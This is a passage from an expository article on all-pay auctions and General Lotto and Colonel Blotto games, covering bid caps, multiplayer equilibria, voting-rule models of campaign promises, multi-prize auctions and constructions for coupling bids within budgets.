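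The less popular party behaves like the weaker bidder. It offers some voters nothing, and takes away what they have, to fund large promises to a favoured minority. In the auction, the weaker bidder bids zero less often when the two bidders' values are closer together. Similarly, campaign finance rules that narrow the gap in popularity may reduce the share of voters who lose everything.

### Caps on bids

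Hart also solves Lotto games with caps on the bids, which he calls "Captain Lotto" games, and uses them to solve auctions with caps.

A shared cap c on bids doesn't change the players' winning chances in the Lotto game, as long as neither player's average bid is above c. Suppose B has the higher average, b, and b is more than c/2. B can no longer bid uniformly up to 2b, so B bids exactly c with probability (2b − c)/b and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 2(c − b). Against these bids, A still can't win more than a/(2b) of the time.

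The payoffs in the expenditure game therefore stay the same, and the only change is that neither bidder can spend more than c. Che and Gale found that a cap between vA/2 and vA changes the bids but not the average spending, because B wants to spend vA/2 and the cap still allows it. If the cap is below vA/2, both bidders spend as much as they can, so they always bid the cap.

Different caps for the two bidders have a larger effect. Suppose B, the stronger bidder, has to bid less than c, while A can bid c and be sure of winning. If A spends more than c/2 on average and B spends less, their best Lotto strategies are as follows:

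- A bids c with probability (2a − c)/c and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and c.
- B bids zero with probability 1 − 2b/c and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and c.

B can win only if both draw a bid from the uniform part, and then wins half the time. So B's chance of winning is 2b(c − a)/c². For a cap below vA, each bidder again spends until one more unit wins back exactly what it costs:

A's spending: a = c − c²/(2vB),

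B's spending: b = c²/(2vA).

A's payoff is vA − c and B's is zero. Cohen, Levi and Sela (2017), in *All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Effort Constraints*, restrict bids to multiples of a small unit and find that the payoffs approach these amounts as the unit shrinks.

The bidders' total spending rises with the cap c, so a seller who wants the most revenue sets c just below vA. As c approaches vA, total spending approaches 3vA/2 − vA²/(2vB). If the bidders value the prize at 2 and 8/3, this limit is 2.25, compared with 1.75 without caps. The stronger bidder spends almost the same as without caps. The weaker bidder now bids the cap about a quarter of the time, instead of bidding zero a quarter of the time. The stronger bidder wins about 3/8 of the time instead of 5/8 and no longer makes a profit.

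The cap has to be quite loose for this to work. If the stronger bidder has to bid less than 1.5, total spending is only about 1.64. If the cap is exactly 2, the weaker bidder breaks even by bidding 2, so bidding zero is equally good. This creates a continuum of equilibria, with total spending from 1.75 to 2.25.

Szech points out that a seller can get essentially the same bids as with Hart's best caps by setting one cap of vA for both bidders and letting the weaker bidder win every tie. The total can be even higher if the seller can also choose a tie-breaking rule that favours the weaker bidder only slightly. The table compares these rules when the weaker bidder values the prize at 2.

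| Rule | Average total | Stronger bidder's value is 8/3 | Stronger bidder's value is extremely high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | vA/2 + vA²/(2vB) | 1.75 | 1 |
| Best common cap, equal chances in a tie | vA | 2 | 2 |
| Best separate caps | 3vA/2 − vA²/(2vB) | 2.25 | 3 |
| Best common cap and tie-breaking rule | 2vAvB/(vA + vB) | 2.29 | 4 |

Under the last rule, if the bidders value the prize at 2 and 8/3, both always bid 8/7. The weaker bidder wins the tie with probability 4/7, so both break even on average.

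*The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (2024) again works in the other direction, using known solutions for capped all-pay auctions to solve a Lotto game in which one player's bids have an upper limit. These solutions cover only some budgets, so the rest needed a separate proof. For example, when the uncapped player spends at least half the cap on average, the capped player gains nothing by spending more than half the cap on average. A bidder who pays for their bids would therefore not spend more than that, but a Lotto player can have a larger budget.

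### Three or more bidders

Hart's reduction works only if average spending determines how often each bidder wins. This holds with two bidders and one prize, because each bidder can guarantee their equilibrium chance of winning in the Lotto game. With three or more bidders, this guarantee can fail.

An equilibrium of the auction is still an equilibrium of the Lotto game with the same averages. But the Lotto game may have other equilibria, which would leave the payoffs of the expenditure game unclear. Dulleck and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, and give an example with several players and several prizes that has more than one equilibrium.

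The same problem can arise with two players if they compete for several prizes and disagree about their relative values. In the earlier example with 20 contests, each player spends 1 on average in all five equilibria, but their winnings differ.

Even if we pick one Lotto equilibrium for each set of averages, the expenditure game can give the wrong answer. Suppose three bidders value the prize at 1. In the symmetric equilibrium of the auction, each spends 1/3 on average and breaks even. Now let bidder 3 spend 2/15 on average, while the other two stay at 1/3. The Lotto game with these averages has an equilibrium with a free threshold, like those Baye and colleagues found in the auction. In it, bidder 3 bids zero about 79% of the time and otherwise bids between 0.50 and 0.80, while the other two spread their bids between 0 and 0.80.

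Bidder 3 then wins 1/6 of the time and pays 2/15, for a profit of 1/30. So if the bidders play this equilibrium after the change, spending 1/3 each is not an equilibrium of the expenditure game, although it is one in the auction.

The profit comes from how the other two bidders respond. When bidder 3 spends less, the other two make fewer high bids and compete harder with each other at low ones. Each of them then wins about 41.7% of the time, compared with 43.3% if both kept their old bids. In the auction, they don't see that bidder 3 has cut spending, so they keep their old bids and bidder 3 only breaks even. This can't happen with two bidders, because a rival who switches to their best Lotto strategy never helps the other bidder.

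Nobody seems to have extended the expenditure game to three or more bidders. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the auction with more than two capped bidders was still unsolved. They computed equilibria numerically for bids in multiples of a small unit, without using a Lotto game.

In one example from Cohen and colleagues, three bidders value the prize at 100, 6 and 6, with caps of 3, 4 and 4, and bids must be whole numbers. In one equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 1, while the others each bid 4 two thirds of the time and zero otherwise. The first bidder wins only when both others bid zero, which happens one time in nine, but still makes an average profit of about 10.1. The other two break even. Cohen and colleagues use the example to show that, with three bidders, different equilibria of the same auction can give the profit to different bidders.

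## Does the correspondence survive with three or more players?

The correspondence survives if budgets only have to hold on average. For any number of players, every equilibrium of a General Lotto game matches an equilibrium of separate all-pay auctions, and vice versa. But the correspondence is harder to use with three or more players, because the same shadow prices can go with many different sets of bids. With two players, each auction has only one equilibrium, so the shadow prices determine the bids.

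### The proof for any number of players

Suppose k bidders take part in n all-pay auctions at once, and their bids form an equilibrium. The same bids are also an equilibrium of the Lotto game in which unspent money is worthless and each bidder's average budget equals their average spending in the auction equilibrium.

To see why, suppose a player could switch to a strategy that wins more on average without exceeding this budget. That strategy would have been better in the auctions too, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium there. Because the rivals' bids stay fixed, the argument applies to any number of rivals.

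For example, suppose three bidders in an all-pay auction value the prize at 2, 1 and 1. In the equilibrium where the two weaker bidders behave alike, the average bids are 0.448 for the strongest bidder and 0.138 for each of the others. The same bidding strategies are therefore an equilibrium of a Lotto game with one contest and budgets of 0.448, 0.138 and 0.138. The players in the Lotto game can all value the contest at 1, because halving the strongest player's winnings does not change which bids are best for that player. The strongest player wins 72% of the time and the others 14% each.

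To go from a Lotto game to auctions, we need a shadow price for each player. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game*, prove that one always exists in equilibrium. Write uᵢⱼ(x) for what player i wins on average by bidding x in contest j, given the rivals' bids. Then there is a positive number λᵢ, the same in every contest, and a number bᵢⱼ for each contest, which is never negative, such that

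uᵢⱼ(x) ≤ λᵢx + bᵢⱼ for every bid x,

and the two sides are equal for the bids that player i uses.

If no single λᵢ fitted all of a player's bids, the player could gain by shifting spending between bids. Suppose a player sometimes bids 1 in one contest, where bidding 2 would win 0.3 more, and sometimes bids 4 in another, where bidding 2 would win 0.4 less. Of all draws, they could raise the bid of 1 to 2 on 2% and cut the bid of 4 to 2 on 1%. Their average spending would stay the same, but their average winnings would rise by 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002. This works only if the budget applies to average spending, because the player spends more on some draws and less on others. A player with a hard budget would have to make both changes on the same draw.

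The rest takes one line. Let vᵢⱼ be the value of contest j to player i, and let pᵢⱼ(x) be the chance that a bid of x wins it. Then uᵢⱼ(x) = vᵢⱼ · pᵢⱼ(x). Subtracting λᵢx from both sides and dividing by λᵢ gives

(vᵢⱼ/λᵢ) · pᵢⱼ(x) − x ≤ bᵢⱼ/λᵢ.

The left-hand side is the payoff from bidding x in an all-pay auction for a prize that player i values at vᵢⱼ/λᵢ. Every bid the player uses reaches the upper limit, so no other bid is better. This is true of every player in every contest, so the bids are an equilibrium of the auctions.

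Player i's profit in auction j is bᵢⱼ/λᵢ. In the Lotto game, player i wins λᵢBᵢ plus the sum of the bᵢⱼ, where Bᵢ is their budget. In the example with budgets of 0.448, 0.138 and 0.138, the strongest player has a shadow price of 1/2 and makes a profit of 1 in the auction, so they win 0.224 + 0.5 = 0.724. The other two have a shadow price of 1 and make no profit, so each wins 0.138.

Liu and colleagues also show that at most one player in each contest has a positive bᵢⱼ. Such a player wins some of the time even with a bid close to zero, which is possible only if all the rivals sometimes bid exactly zero. If two players had a positive bᵢⱼ in the same contest, everyone would sometimes bid zero at once, and any of them could gain by bidding slightly more.

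A Lotto game with any budgets and values has at least one equilibrium, so suitable shadow prices always exist. Liu and colleagues prove this by first allowing only bids on a grid, where a standard fixed-point theorem applies, and then making the grid finer. But the shadow prices may not be enough to determine the bids. For example, if three players have the same shadow price and value a contest equally, one of them may bid only above a threshold, and changing that threshold changes how much each player spends.

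### Equal budgets

Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, so three players with budgets of 1 compete in three contests worth 1 each. If they all behave alike, they have the same shadow price λ, and each contest matches an all-pay auction with three bidders who value the prize at 1/λ. In the symmetric equilibrium of that auction, each bidder's average bid is a third of the prize's value, or 1/(3λ). Over three contests this adds up to 1/λ, which must equal the budget of 1. So λ is 1, and in each contest each player bids at most x with probability √x, for x between 0 and 1.

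With only Alice and Bob, an extra unit of budget won 1.5 contests, so a contest was worth 2/3 of a unit. With a third player, an extra unit wins only one contest, so a contest is worth a full unit. Each player's expected winnings fall from 1.5 contests to 1, and the highest bid rises from 2/3 of a unit to 1.

The same steps work for any number of players and for contests of different values, as long as the players agree on the values. Let contest j be worth vⱼ and let all the contests together be worth V. With budgets of 1, the average bids add up to V/(kλ) = 1, so λ = V/k. The implicit value of contest j is k·vⱼ/V, and

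Fⱼ(x) = (V·x/(k·vⱼ))^(1/(k−1)) for x between 0 and k·vⱼ/V.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe this bid as k·vⱼ/V times a Beta(1/(k−1), 1) variable. This variable lies between 0 and 1, is at most y with probability y^(1/(k−1)), and averages 1/k.

No player can gain by deviating. If all k − 1 rivals bid this way, a bid of x up to k·vⱼ/V wins contest j with probability V·x/(k·vⱼ), so its expected winnings are V·x/k. A higher bid wins for certain, but it wins only vⱼ, which is less than V·x/k. So each unit of budget wins at most V/k on average in any contest, and a budget of 1 wins at most V/k in total. A player who bids like the others wins exactly that much on average. If all players have the same larger budget, their bids grow in proportion and their expected winnings stay at V/k.

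The table shows how bids change with the number of players when there are 12 equal contests and each player has a budget of 12, so the average bid is always 1.

| Players | Highest bid | Median bid | Chance of bidding less than 0.1 | Chance of bidding more than 1 | Share of budget spent on bids above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 18% | 42% | 81% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 38% | 33% | 87% |
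| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 60% | 23% | 92% |

With ten players, each bids almost nothing in about seven of the 12 contests and spends nearly all of its budget on two or three. In equilibrium, a bid of 5 must win half the time. To win, it has to beat nine rivals at once, so each rival must bid less than 5 about 93% of the time.

In a single auction with a fixed prize, bidders bid less on average as more of them join, but the most anyone would bid stays equal to the value of the prize. In the Lotto game, the average bid can't fall, because leftover budget is worthless. The shadow price of budget falls instead, so the implicit prize value and the most anyone would bid both rise.

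With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player their equilibrium winnings. Suppose Alice bids as above, but Bob always bids 1/3 in each of the three contests and Carol puts her whole budget into one contest chosen at random. Carol wins that contest, so she still gets her equilibrium winnings of 1. In each of the other two, Alice beats Bob only 42% of the time, so on average she wins about 0.85 contests instead of 1, and Bob wins about 1.15. Neither Bob nor Carol could have gained by changing strategy alone, but together they can reduce Alice's winnings.

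A budget is an extreme spending cost, since units within it are free and no more are available. A similar correspondence holds for costs that rise more gradually. In Whitmeyer (2026), *Distributional Competition*, players choose any distribution of performance, at a cost that can depend on the whole distribution. The all-pay auction is the special case where the cost of a distribution is the average cost of the bids in it. Whitmeyer shows that a symmetric equilibrium needs the same kind of condition as before. The expected prize minus the marginal cost must be equal at all performance levels that players use, and no higher at any other.

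For example, suppose four players compete for a prize worth 1, and a player who spends m on average incurs a cost of m²/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each spends 1/2 on average. The marginal cost is then 1/2 per unit, so the players bid as if they were in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 2. Bidders in that auction break even on average. In the original contest, each player wins 1/4 on average at a cost of 1/8, because the earlier units cost less than the last one.

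### Players who divide up the contests

Players with equal budgets don't have to behave alike. Suppose four players each have a budget of 1, and there are four contests worth 1 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player bids at most x in each contest with probability equal to the cube root of x, and wins one contest on average.

But the four players can also split into pairs, with A and B competing only for contests 1 and 2, and C and D only for contests 3 and 4. Each player picks a number x uniformly between 0 and 1 and bids x in one of their contests and 1 − x in the other. If A bids more than B in contest 1, A bids less than B in contest 2, so each player always wins exactly one contest.

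Suppose A considers other bids. In contests 1 and 2, A faces only B, whose bids are uniform, so a bid of z wins with probability z. In contests 3 and 4, A would have to beat both C and D, so a bid of z wins with probability z², which is less than z unless z is 0 or 1. A bid above 1 always wins, but it uses more than one unit to win one contest. So A can't expect to win more than one contest per unit of budget. The same is true for the other players, so this is an equilibrium with either average or hard budgets.

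All four players have a shadow price of 1, as in the symmetric equilibrium, so each contest still corresponds to an all-pay auction with four bidders who value the prize at 1. The pairs' play corresponds to an asymmetric equilibrium of that auction, in which two bidders are active and the other two always bid zero.

In a single auction, any two of the four bidders could be the active ones. In the Lotto game, the budgets limit who can stay out of which contests. When two players are active in a contest, each spends 1/2 on average, so each player must be active in exactly two contests to use a budget of 1. A and B could not be the active pair in all four contests, because each would need a budget of 2, and C and D would leave theirs unused.

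The players could also form a ring, with A and B competing in contest 1, B and C in contest 2, C and D in contest 3, and D and A in contest 4. Or each player could stay out of a different contest, which leaves three active bidders in each, who each spend 1/3 on average. Each of them would bid at most x with probability √x, so an outsider's bid of x would win with probability x√x, which is again less than x.

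In each of these equilibria, every player wins one contest on average, and the bids in a contest add up to 1 on average. But the highest bid averages 0.67 when two players are active and 0.57 when all four are. The budgets and values don't determine which equilibrium the players will use.

A Blotto equilibrium with hard budgets may not correspond to any set of separate auctions. In the earlier example with three players and three contests, each player can put their whole budget of 1 into a different contest and win it. This is an equilibrium only because a player can at best tie in a rival's contest. If budgets only had to hold on average, a player could win a rival's contest 99% of the time by bidding 1.01 there with that probability and zero otherwise. They would also get a third of their own contest, where all three players would now bid zero. So the bids are not a Lotto equilibrium, and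 no set of prizes can make them an equilibrium of separate auctions.

### Elections with many candidates

*Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) uses a Lotto game with many players to compare voting rules. Each candidate promises money to the voters, in nonnegative amounts that must average 1 per voter. The candidate chooses one distribution and draws an offer from it independently for each voter. The voters are otherwise alike, and each one ranks the candidates by their offers, so each voter is a contest in which the offers are bids.

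Under plurality voting, only the candidate who makes the best offer gets the vote, as in the standard game. Under other voting rules, second place or lower can also earn something. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) defines a family of "rank-scoring rules", in which a voter gives 1 point to their favourite candidate, 0 to the one they like least, and fixed amounts from 0 to 1 to the others. With three candidates, second place is worth 0 points under plurality voting, half a point under Borda voting, and a full point under negative voting, in which each voter votes against one candidate.

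A candidate wants to score as many points as possible on average. The total number of points is fixed, so if the other candidates all behave alike, a candidate who scores above the average beats all of them.

Suppose there are three candidates, second place is worth s points, and both rivals offer at most x with probability F(x). An offer of x then comes first with probability F(x)² and second with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). An offer close to zero almost always comes last, so it scores almost nothing. As in the standard game, the expected points must rise in proportion to the offer:

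F(x)² + 2s·F(x)(1 − F(x)) = λx.

Each voter gives out 1 + s points, so the three candidates average (1 + s)/3 points each. The average offer is 1, so λ is also (1 + s)/3. The highest offer always scores 1 point, so it equals 1/λ, or 3/(1 + s).

| Voting rule | Points for second place | F(x) | Highest offer | Median offer | Voters offered less than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | √(x/3) | 3 | 0.75 | 41% |
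| Borda | 1/2 | x/2 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Negative | 1 | 1 − √(1 − 2x/3) | 1.5 | 1.125 | 18% |

Under plurality voting, a candidate gets nothing for being a voter's second choice, so candidates make large promises to some voters and neglect many others. Under Borda voting, a better offer to a neglected voter can help even if it only raises the candidate from third place to second, so promises are more equal. Under negative voting, a candidate only has to avoid being a voter's last choice, and most voters get an offer slightly above the average.

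Under Borda voting with k candidates, a candidate gets 1/(k − 1) of a point for each rival whose offer they beat. The expected score from an offer of x is therefore F(x), however many rivals there are. So the offers are always uniform between 0 and 2, as in an election with two candidates.

Under plurality voting, each candidate's promises become more unequal as more candidates join. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, and is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when a few people get almost everything. With k candidates, the Gini coefficient of one candidate's promises is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 1/3 with two candidates, 1/2 with three and 0.82 with ten.

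Parties make the same promises under proportional representation as under plurality voting with a single winner, but voters end up with different incomes. Giertz uses Myerson's model to calculate incomes after the election and finds more inequality under plurality voting for any given number of parties. Inequality also rises faster under plurality voting as the number of parties grows.

The shadow price λ in this model equals the average number of points a voter gives each candidate, which is 1/3 under plurality voting with three candidates and 1/2 under Borda voting. The political scientist Gary Cox had derived the same average in a different model, where candidates choose between two policies. In his model, the average is the largest share of voters whose preferred policy every candidate can ignore in a symmetric equilibrium.

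Myerson applies Cox's result to public goods. Suppose candidates can either divide the money among voters or spend it all on a public good worth B to each voter. If everyone else promises the public good, a candidate can instead offer slightly more than B to slightly less than 1/B of the voters and be ranked first by all of them. This wins the election if 1/B is above the average number of points. With three candidates, all of them promise the public good in equilibrium only if B is more than 3 under plurality voting, 2 under Borda voting or 1.5 under negative voting. These thresholds equal the highest offers in the table.

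Myerson also studied approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like, and the single transferable vote. Candidates made the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee seats to minorities in elections with several winners.

### Auctions with several prizes

When second place earns points, the matching auction has a second prize. The highest bidder wins the first prize, the next highest wins the second, and everyone pays their bid. Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, study this kind of auction with three bidders. If a bidder values the prizes at w₁ and w₂ and both rivals use the distribution F, a bid of x has an expected payoff of

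w₁F(x)² + 2w₂F(x)(1 − F(x)) − x.

Setting this to zero, with w₁ = 1/λ and w₂ = s/λ, gives the condition for the candidates' offers. The candidates therefore behave like equal bidders in the auction with several prizes that Barut and Kovenock analysed in *The symmetric multiple prize all-pay auction with complete information* (1998).

If last place is worth nothing, equal bidders break even on average in the symmetric equilibrium, so their expected bids add up to the total value of the prizes. Three candidates with budgets of 1 per voter spend 3 per voter in total, so the prizes in the matching auction must also add up to 3, whatever the voting rule. The prizes are 3, 0 and 0 under plurality voting, 2, 1 and 0 under Borda voting, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0 under negative voting.

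Negative voting with three candidates is thus a contest for two identical prizes. Economists have used the same model to study risk-taking, with a contestant's average performance as the budget. For example, fund managers of equal ability can't raise their average return, but they can choose how much risk to take in pursuit of a high rank. *Skewing the odds* gives a formula for the equilibrium when contestants of equal ability compete for any number of identical prizes. The equilibrium distributions are generally skewed, as they are under plurality and negative voting, but the contestants never take the maximum possible risk.

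The proof linking Lotto games to auctions still works with several prizes. It requires only that budgets hold on average and that winnings add up across contests, so bids other than the highest can also earn something. But the auctions are harder to solve when the bidders differ.

With a single prize, at most one bidder makes a profit, but with two prizes, two bidders can. Suppose two strong bidders value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, while a weaker bidder values them at 4 and 2. In the equilibrium that Cohen and colleagues find, the weaker bidder always bids zero, so the strong bidders are sure of at least the second prize. They compete only for the difference of 5, bidding uniformly between 0 and 5, and each makes an average profit of 5.

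The bidder who values the first prize least can even be the only one to profit. Suppose three employees compete for two promotions, and two of them want the top job badly but have little interest in the other. The third would be almost equally happy with either job. The first two compete hard for the top job, while the third can profit from the other. Cohen and colleagues also find equilibria with gaps in a player's range of bids.

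## How can many players' bids be made to fit their budgets?

When k players have equal hard budgets, the bid distributions from the symmetric Lotto equilibrium also give a Blotto equilibrium, provided each player can draw their bids jointly so that the total never exceeds the budget. Let each budget be 1, and let V be the total value of the contests. The bid in a contest worth v must then be kv/V times a random number between 0 and 1 that is at most y with probability y^(1/(k−1)). As with two players, the total must equal the budget on every draw.

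### Contests that form equal groups

The first construction of Boix-Adserà and colleagues works when the contests can be sorted into k groups of equal total value. A player divides the budget at random among the groups, then divides each group's share among its contests in proportion to their values.

The random shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. To draw them, the player takes k independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/(k−1) and divides each by their total. When all k parameters of a Dirichlet distribution equal a, each share has a Beta(a, (k−1)a) distribution. Here a = 1/(k−1), so each share has a Beta(1/(k−1), 1) distribution and is at most y with probability y^(1/(k−1)), as required.

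For example, suppose four players each have a budget of 100, and six contests are worth 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Each contest worth 3 forms its own group, and each contest worth 2 is paired with one worth 1. A player who draws shares of 60%, 1%, 30% and 9% bids 60 and 1 in the contests worth 3, 20 and 10 in the first pair, and 6 and 3 in the second.

With two players, one share is a uniform random number and the other is the remainder. With equal contests, the method works only if the number of contests is a multiple of the number of players, so three players can't use it in four equal contests.

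### Three players and a sphere

For three players, Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a second construction, which works whenever no contest is worth more than V/3. It starts with a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. If the point's coordinates are x, y and z, then x² + y² + z² = 1, so a player with three equal contests can bid x², y² and z².

Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, for the same reason that Gross and Wagner's hemisphere gives uniform bids. The square of a coordinate is therefore at most t with probability √t, which is the distribution needed for three players.

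With four equal contests, a player can still pick a point on the same sphere, but now bids

(x + y + z)²/4, (x − y − z)²/4, (−x + y − z)²/4 and (−x − y + z)²/4.

When we multiply out the squares, the products xy, xz and yz cancel, and the total is x² + y² + z², which equals 1. The table shows some possible draws.

| Random point | Contest 1 | Contest 2 | Contest 3 | Contest 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
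| (1, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Each bid depends only on how far the point lies along one of the four directions from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. A sphere looks the same from every direction, so each bid has the same distribution as 3/4 times the square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, as the Lotto marginals require.

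When the contests have different values, the player writes the point as (x, y, z, 0, …, 0), with one coordinate per contest, then rotates it and squares the new coordinates to get the bids. A rotation doesn't change the point's distance from the origin, so the bids still add up to 1. Each new coordinate is a combination of x, y and z. The sum of its squared coefficients, called its weight, is the highest possible bid in that contest, so the weight for contest j has to be 3vⱼ/V.

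We can find a suitable rotation by working with two coordinates at a time. If four contests are worth 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the total, the weights have to be 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. They start at 1, 1, 1 and 0. Rotating the first and fourth coordinates into each other moves weight between them without affecting the others, and we stop when their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Doing the same with the second and fourth gives 0.9 and 0.2, and with the third and fourth, 0.6 and 0.6. This works for any number of contests as long as no weight has to exceed 1, which means that no contest can be worth more than V/3.

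The method does not extend to four players, because they need a random number that is at most t with probability equal to the cube root of t. The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere don't have that distribution, whatever the number of dimensions.

### When one contest is worth too much

If a contest's value v is more than V/k, the highest bid in its Lotto marginal, kv/V, is more than the whole budget. No coupling of the Lotto marginals can then always keep a player's total bid within the budget, so any equilibrium must have different marginals.

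Suppose three players, each with a budget of 1, compete in contests worth 2, 1 and 1. The Lotto marginals require bids of up to 1.5 in the first contest, more than any player has. In one equilibrium, two players bid everything in the first contest and the third bids 1/2 in each of the others. The first two tie and win 1 each, while the third wins 2 with the same budget. If one of the first two moved to the smaller contests, that player could win one of them or tie in both, which is also worth 1. If the third player joined the others in the first contest, all three would tie in every contest and win only 4/3 each.

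If one of the contests is worth at least (k − 1)/k of the total value V, all k players putting their whole budgets there is an equilibrium. Every contest is then tied, so each player wins V/k on average. A player who gave up the largest contest could win at most the other contests, which are together worth V/k or less. With two players, this equilibrium covers every case in which the Lotto marginals fail, but with three it leaves out games whose largest contest is worth between a third and two thirds of the total, as in the example.

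### Four or more players

For four or more players, Boix-Adserà and colleagues left open the games in which no contest is too valuable but the contests do not form k equal groups. An example is four players with five equal contests.

*Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) avoids the problem by replacing the separate contests with a continuous area, such as a territory where mobile networks compete for customers. Each player chooses how much to bid at every point, and points can differ in how valuable they are and how expensive they are to compete in. If no single point has any value, the area can be divided into k parts of equal value, so the Dirichlet construction works for any number of players. On a line where all points are equally valuable and equally expensive, each draw gives a step function with at most k levels.

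Jayanti also proved that the marginals are unique on such a line if all players use the same strategy and the distribution of bids is the same at every point. The proof relies on the fact that, against such rivals, a given bid is equally likely to win anywhere on the line. A player can therefore take any distribution of bids with the right average and arrange the bids along the line from lowest to highest. This fixed allocation uses exactly the budget, so if a different distribution would win more in the Lotto game, a player with a hard budget can use it too. With three players, for example, the equilibrium distribution becomes a bid of 3p² at each point p between 0 and 1. These bids total 1 and win each point with probability p², or a third of the line on average.

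This argument does not help with five indivisible contests, but a theorem from probability theory does. Wang and Wang (2015), in *Joint Mixability*, asked when random variables with given distributions can have a constant sum, a question that came up in the study of financial risk. There are usable criteria only for special families of distributions, as *Joint Exclusivity* (2026) notes. One such family consists of distributions on bounded ranges whose densities never increase, so that low values are at least as likely as high ones. If every range starts at zero, a coupling with a constant sum exists exactly when

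largest highest value ≤ sum of the averages ≤ sum of the highest values − largest highest value.

The bids of k equal players meet these conditions if no contest is worth more than V/k. For k = 2 the density of each bid is flat. For larger k it falls as the bid rises and is infinite at zero, but Wang and Wang approximate each density by finite steps and then take a limit, so their result still applies. The average bids add up to 1, and the highest bid in contest j is kvⱼ/V. The first inequality therefore requires kvⱼ/V to be at most 1 in every contest, which is the same as vⱼ ≤ V/k. The highest bids add up to k, so the right-hand side of the second inequality is at least k − 1, and that inequality also holds.

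So for any number of players with equal budgets, the Lotto marginals give a Blotto equilibrium exactly when no contest is worth more than V/k. In the game with four players and five equal contests, the highest bid is 0.8 and the average is 0.2, so the theorem's condition holds, since 0.8 ≤ 1 ≤ 3.2. The general result follows from the theorem, but nobody seems to have stated it for Blotto games. Wang and Wang do not mention Blotto games, and Perchet and colleagues, who later applied the theory to them, considered only two players.

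The proof starts with three bids and then extends the result to more. For three bids, it divides the distributions into small matching pieces. In one kind of piece, one bid is close to the whole budget and the other two are close to zero. Within each piece, the bids can be coupled so that their total is always close to the budget, and the error shrinks to zero as the division becomes finer.

With four or more bids, the proof merges the two with the lowest averages, which add up to at most half the budget. These two bids can then be drawn jointly so that their sum never exceeds the budget and again has a density that never increases. The sum replaces the two bids, leaving one fewer bid to couple. Repeating this eventually leaves three bids.

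### Finding the bids

The theorem shows that a coupling exists but gives no simple way to draw the bids. Wang and Wang write that an explicit joint distribution "seems to be very difficult to write down".

For arbitrary distributions, deciding whether a coupling exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. Suppose a player has to bid either 0 or a fixed amount in each of four contests, with equal probability. If the amounts are 3, 5, 6 and 8, the average total is 11. The player can toss a coin to choose between bidding 3 and 8 or bidding 5 and 6, with 0 in the other two contests, and always spends 11. If the last amount is 10 instead of 8, the average total is 12, but no selection from 3, 5, 6 and 10 adds up to 12, so no coupling exists. For any number of contests, a coupling of such bids exists exactly when the amounts can be divided into two groups with the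 same sum, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-hard problem.

For two players, Perchet and colleagues avoid this difficulty by first reducing the game to at most four bids. They then restrict the bids to a finite grid and give each combination of bids a probability, favouring those that add up to the budget. They rescale these probabilities to correct one contest's marginal at a time, until all the marginals are nearly right. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bids, so the method is practical only after the reduction.

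A similar reduction is possible with more players who have equal budgets. If a player always bids in two contests in proportion to their values, the two behave like a single contest with their combined value. We can keep merging contests as long as no group becomes worth more than V/k. When no more merges are possible, any two groups are together worth more than V/k, so there are fewer than 2k groups. For example, seven players with 100 equal contests can form seven groups of 14 and one group of two, so each player has to couple only eight bids. The rescaling method should then give approximate couplings, although nobody seems to have worked this out for more than three players.

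The algorithms in Bichler and Ghosh's November 2026 paper on efficient computation cover only two players, so they do not fill this gap. When the Lotto marginals fit the budgets, they draw exact equilibrium bids in time proportional to the number of contests. For other budgets, they compute each player's strategy separately by minimizing the opponent's best possible payoff. This works because one player's gain is the other's loss, which is not true of any two players in a larger game. The only efficient methods the paper mentions for drawing equilibrium bids with more players are those that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found for certain symmetric games.

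A game with equal budgets can still be hard to solve if the players value the battlefields differently. In *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) study games with indivisible units and any number of players. They prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. This holds even if every player has only three units.

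With so few units, each player has a manageable number of possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players' choices affect one another. Bichler and Ghosh build games in which the players' bids imitate a circuit of logic gates, so an equilibrium gives a consistent setting for the whole circuit.

If every player has one unit and players who tie share the prize equally, a computer can quickly find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Whether this is also true with two units is still unknown. If contests can favour some players in a tie, the problem is hard even when everyone has one unit and agrees on the values.

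### Yes-or-no bids

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also introduced a "Boolean" Blotto game, in which a player can only enter a contest or stay out. The budget is the number of contests a player can enter. Everyone who enters a contest shares its value equally, and if nobody enters, all the players share it.

With two players, entering a contest worth v always adds v/2 to a player's winnings. If the rival stays out, entering turns a tie into a win, and if the rival enters, it turns a loss into a tie. Both players therefore enter the most valuable contests.

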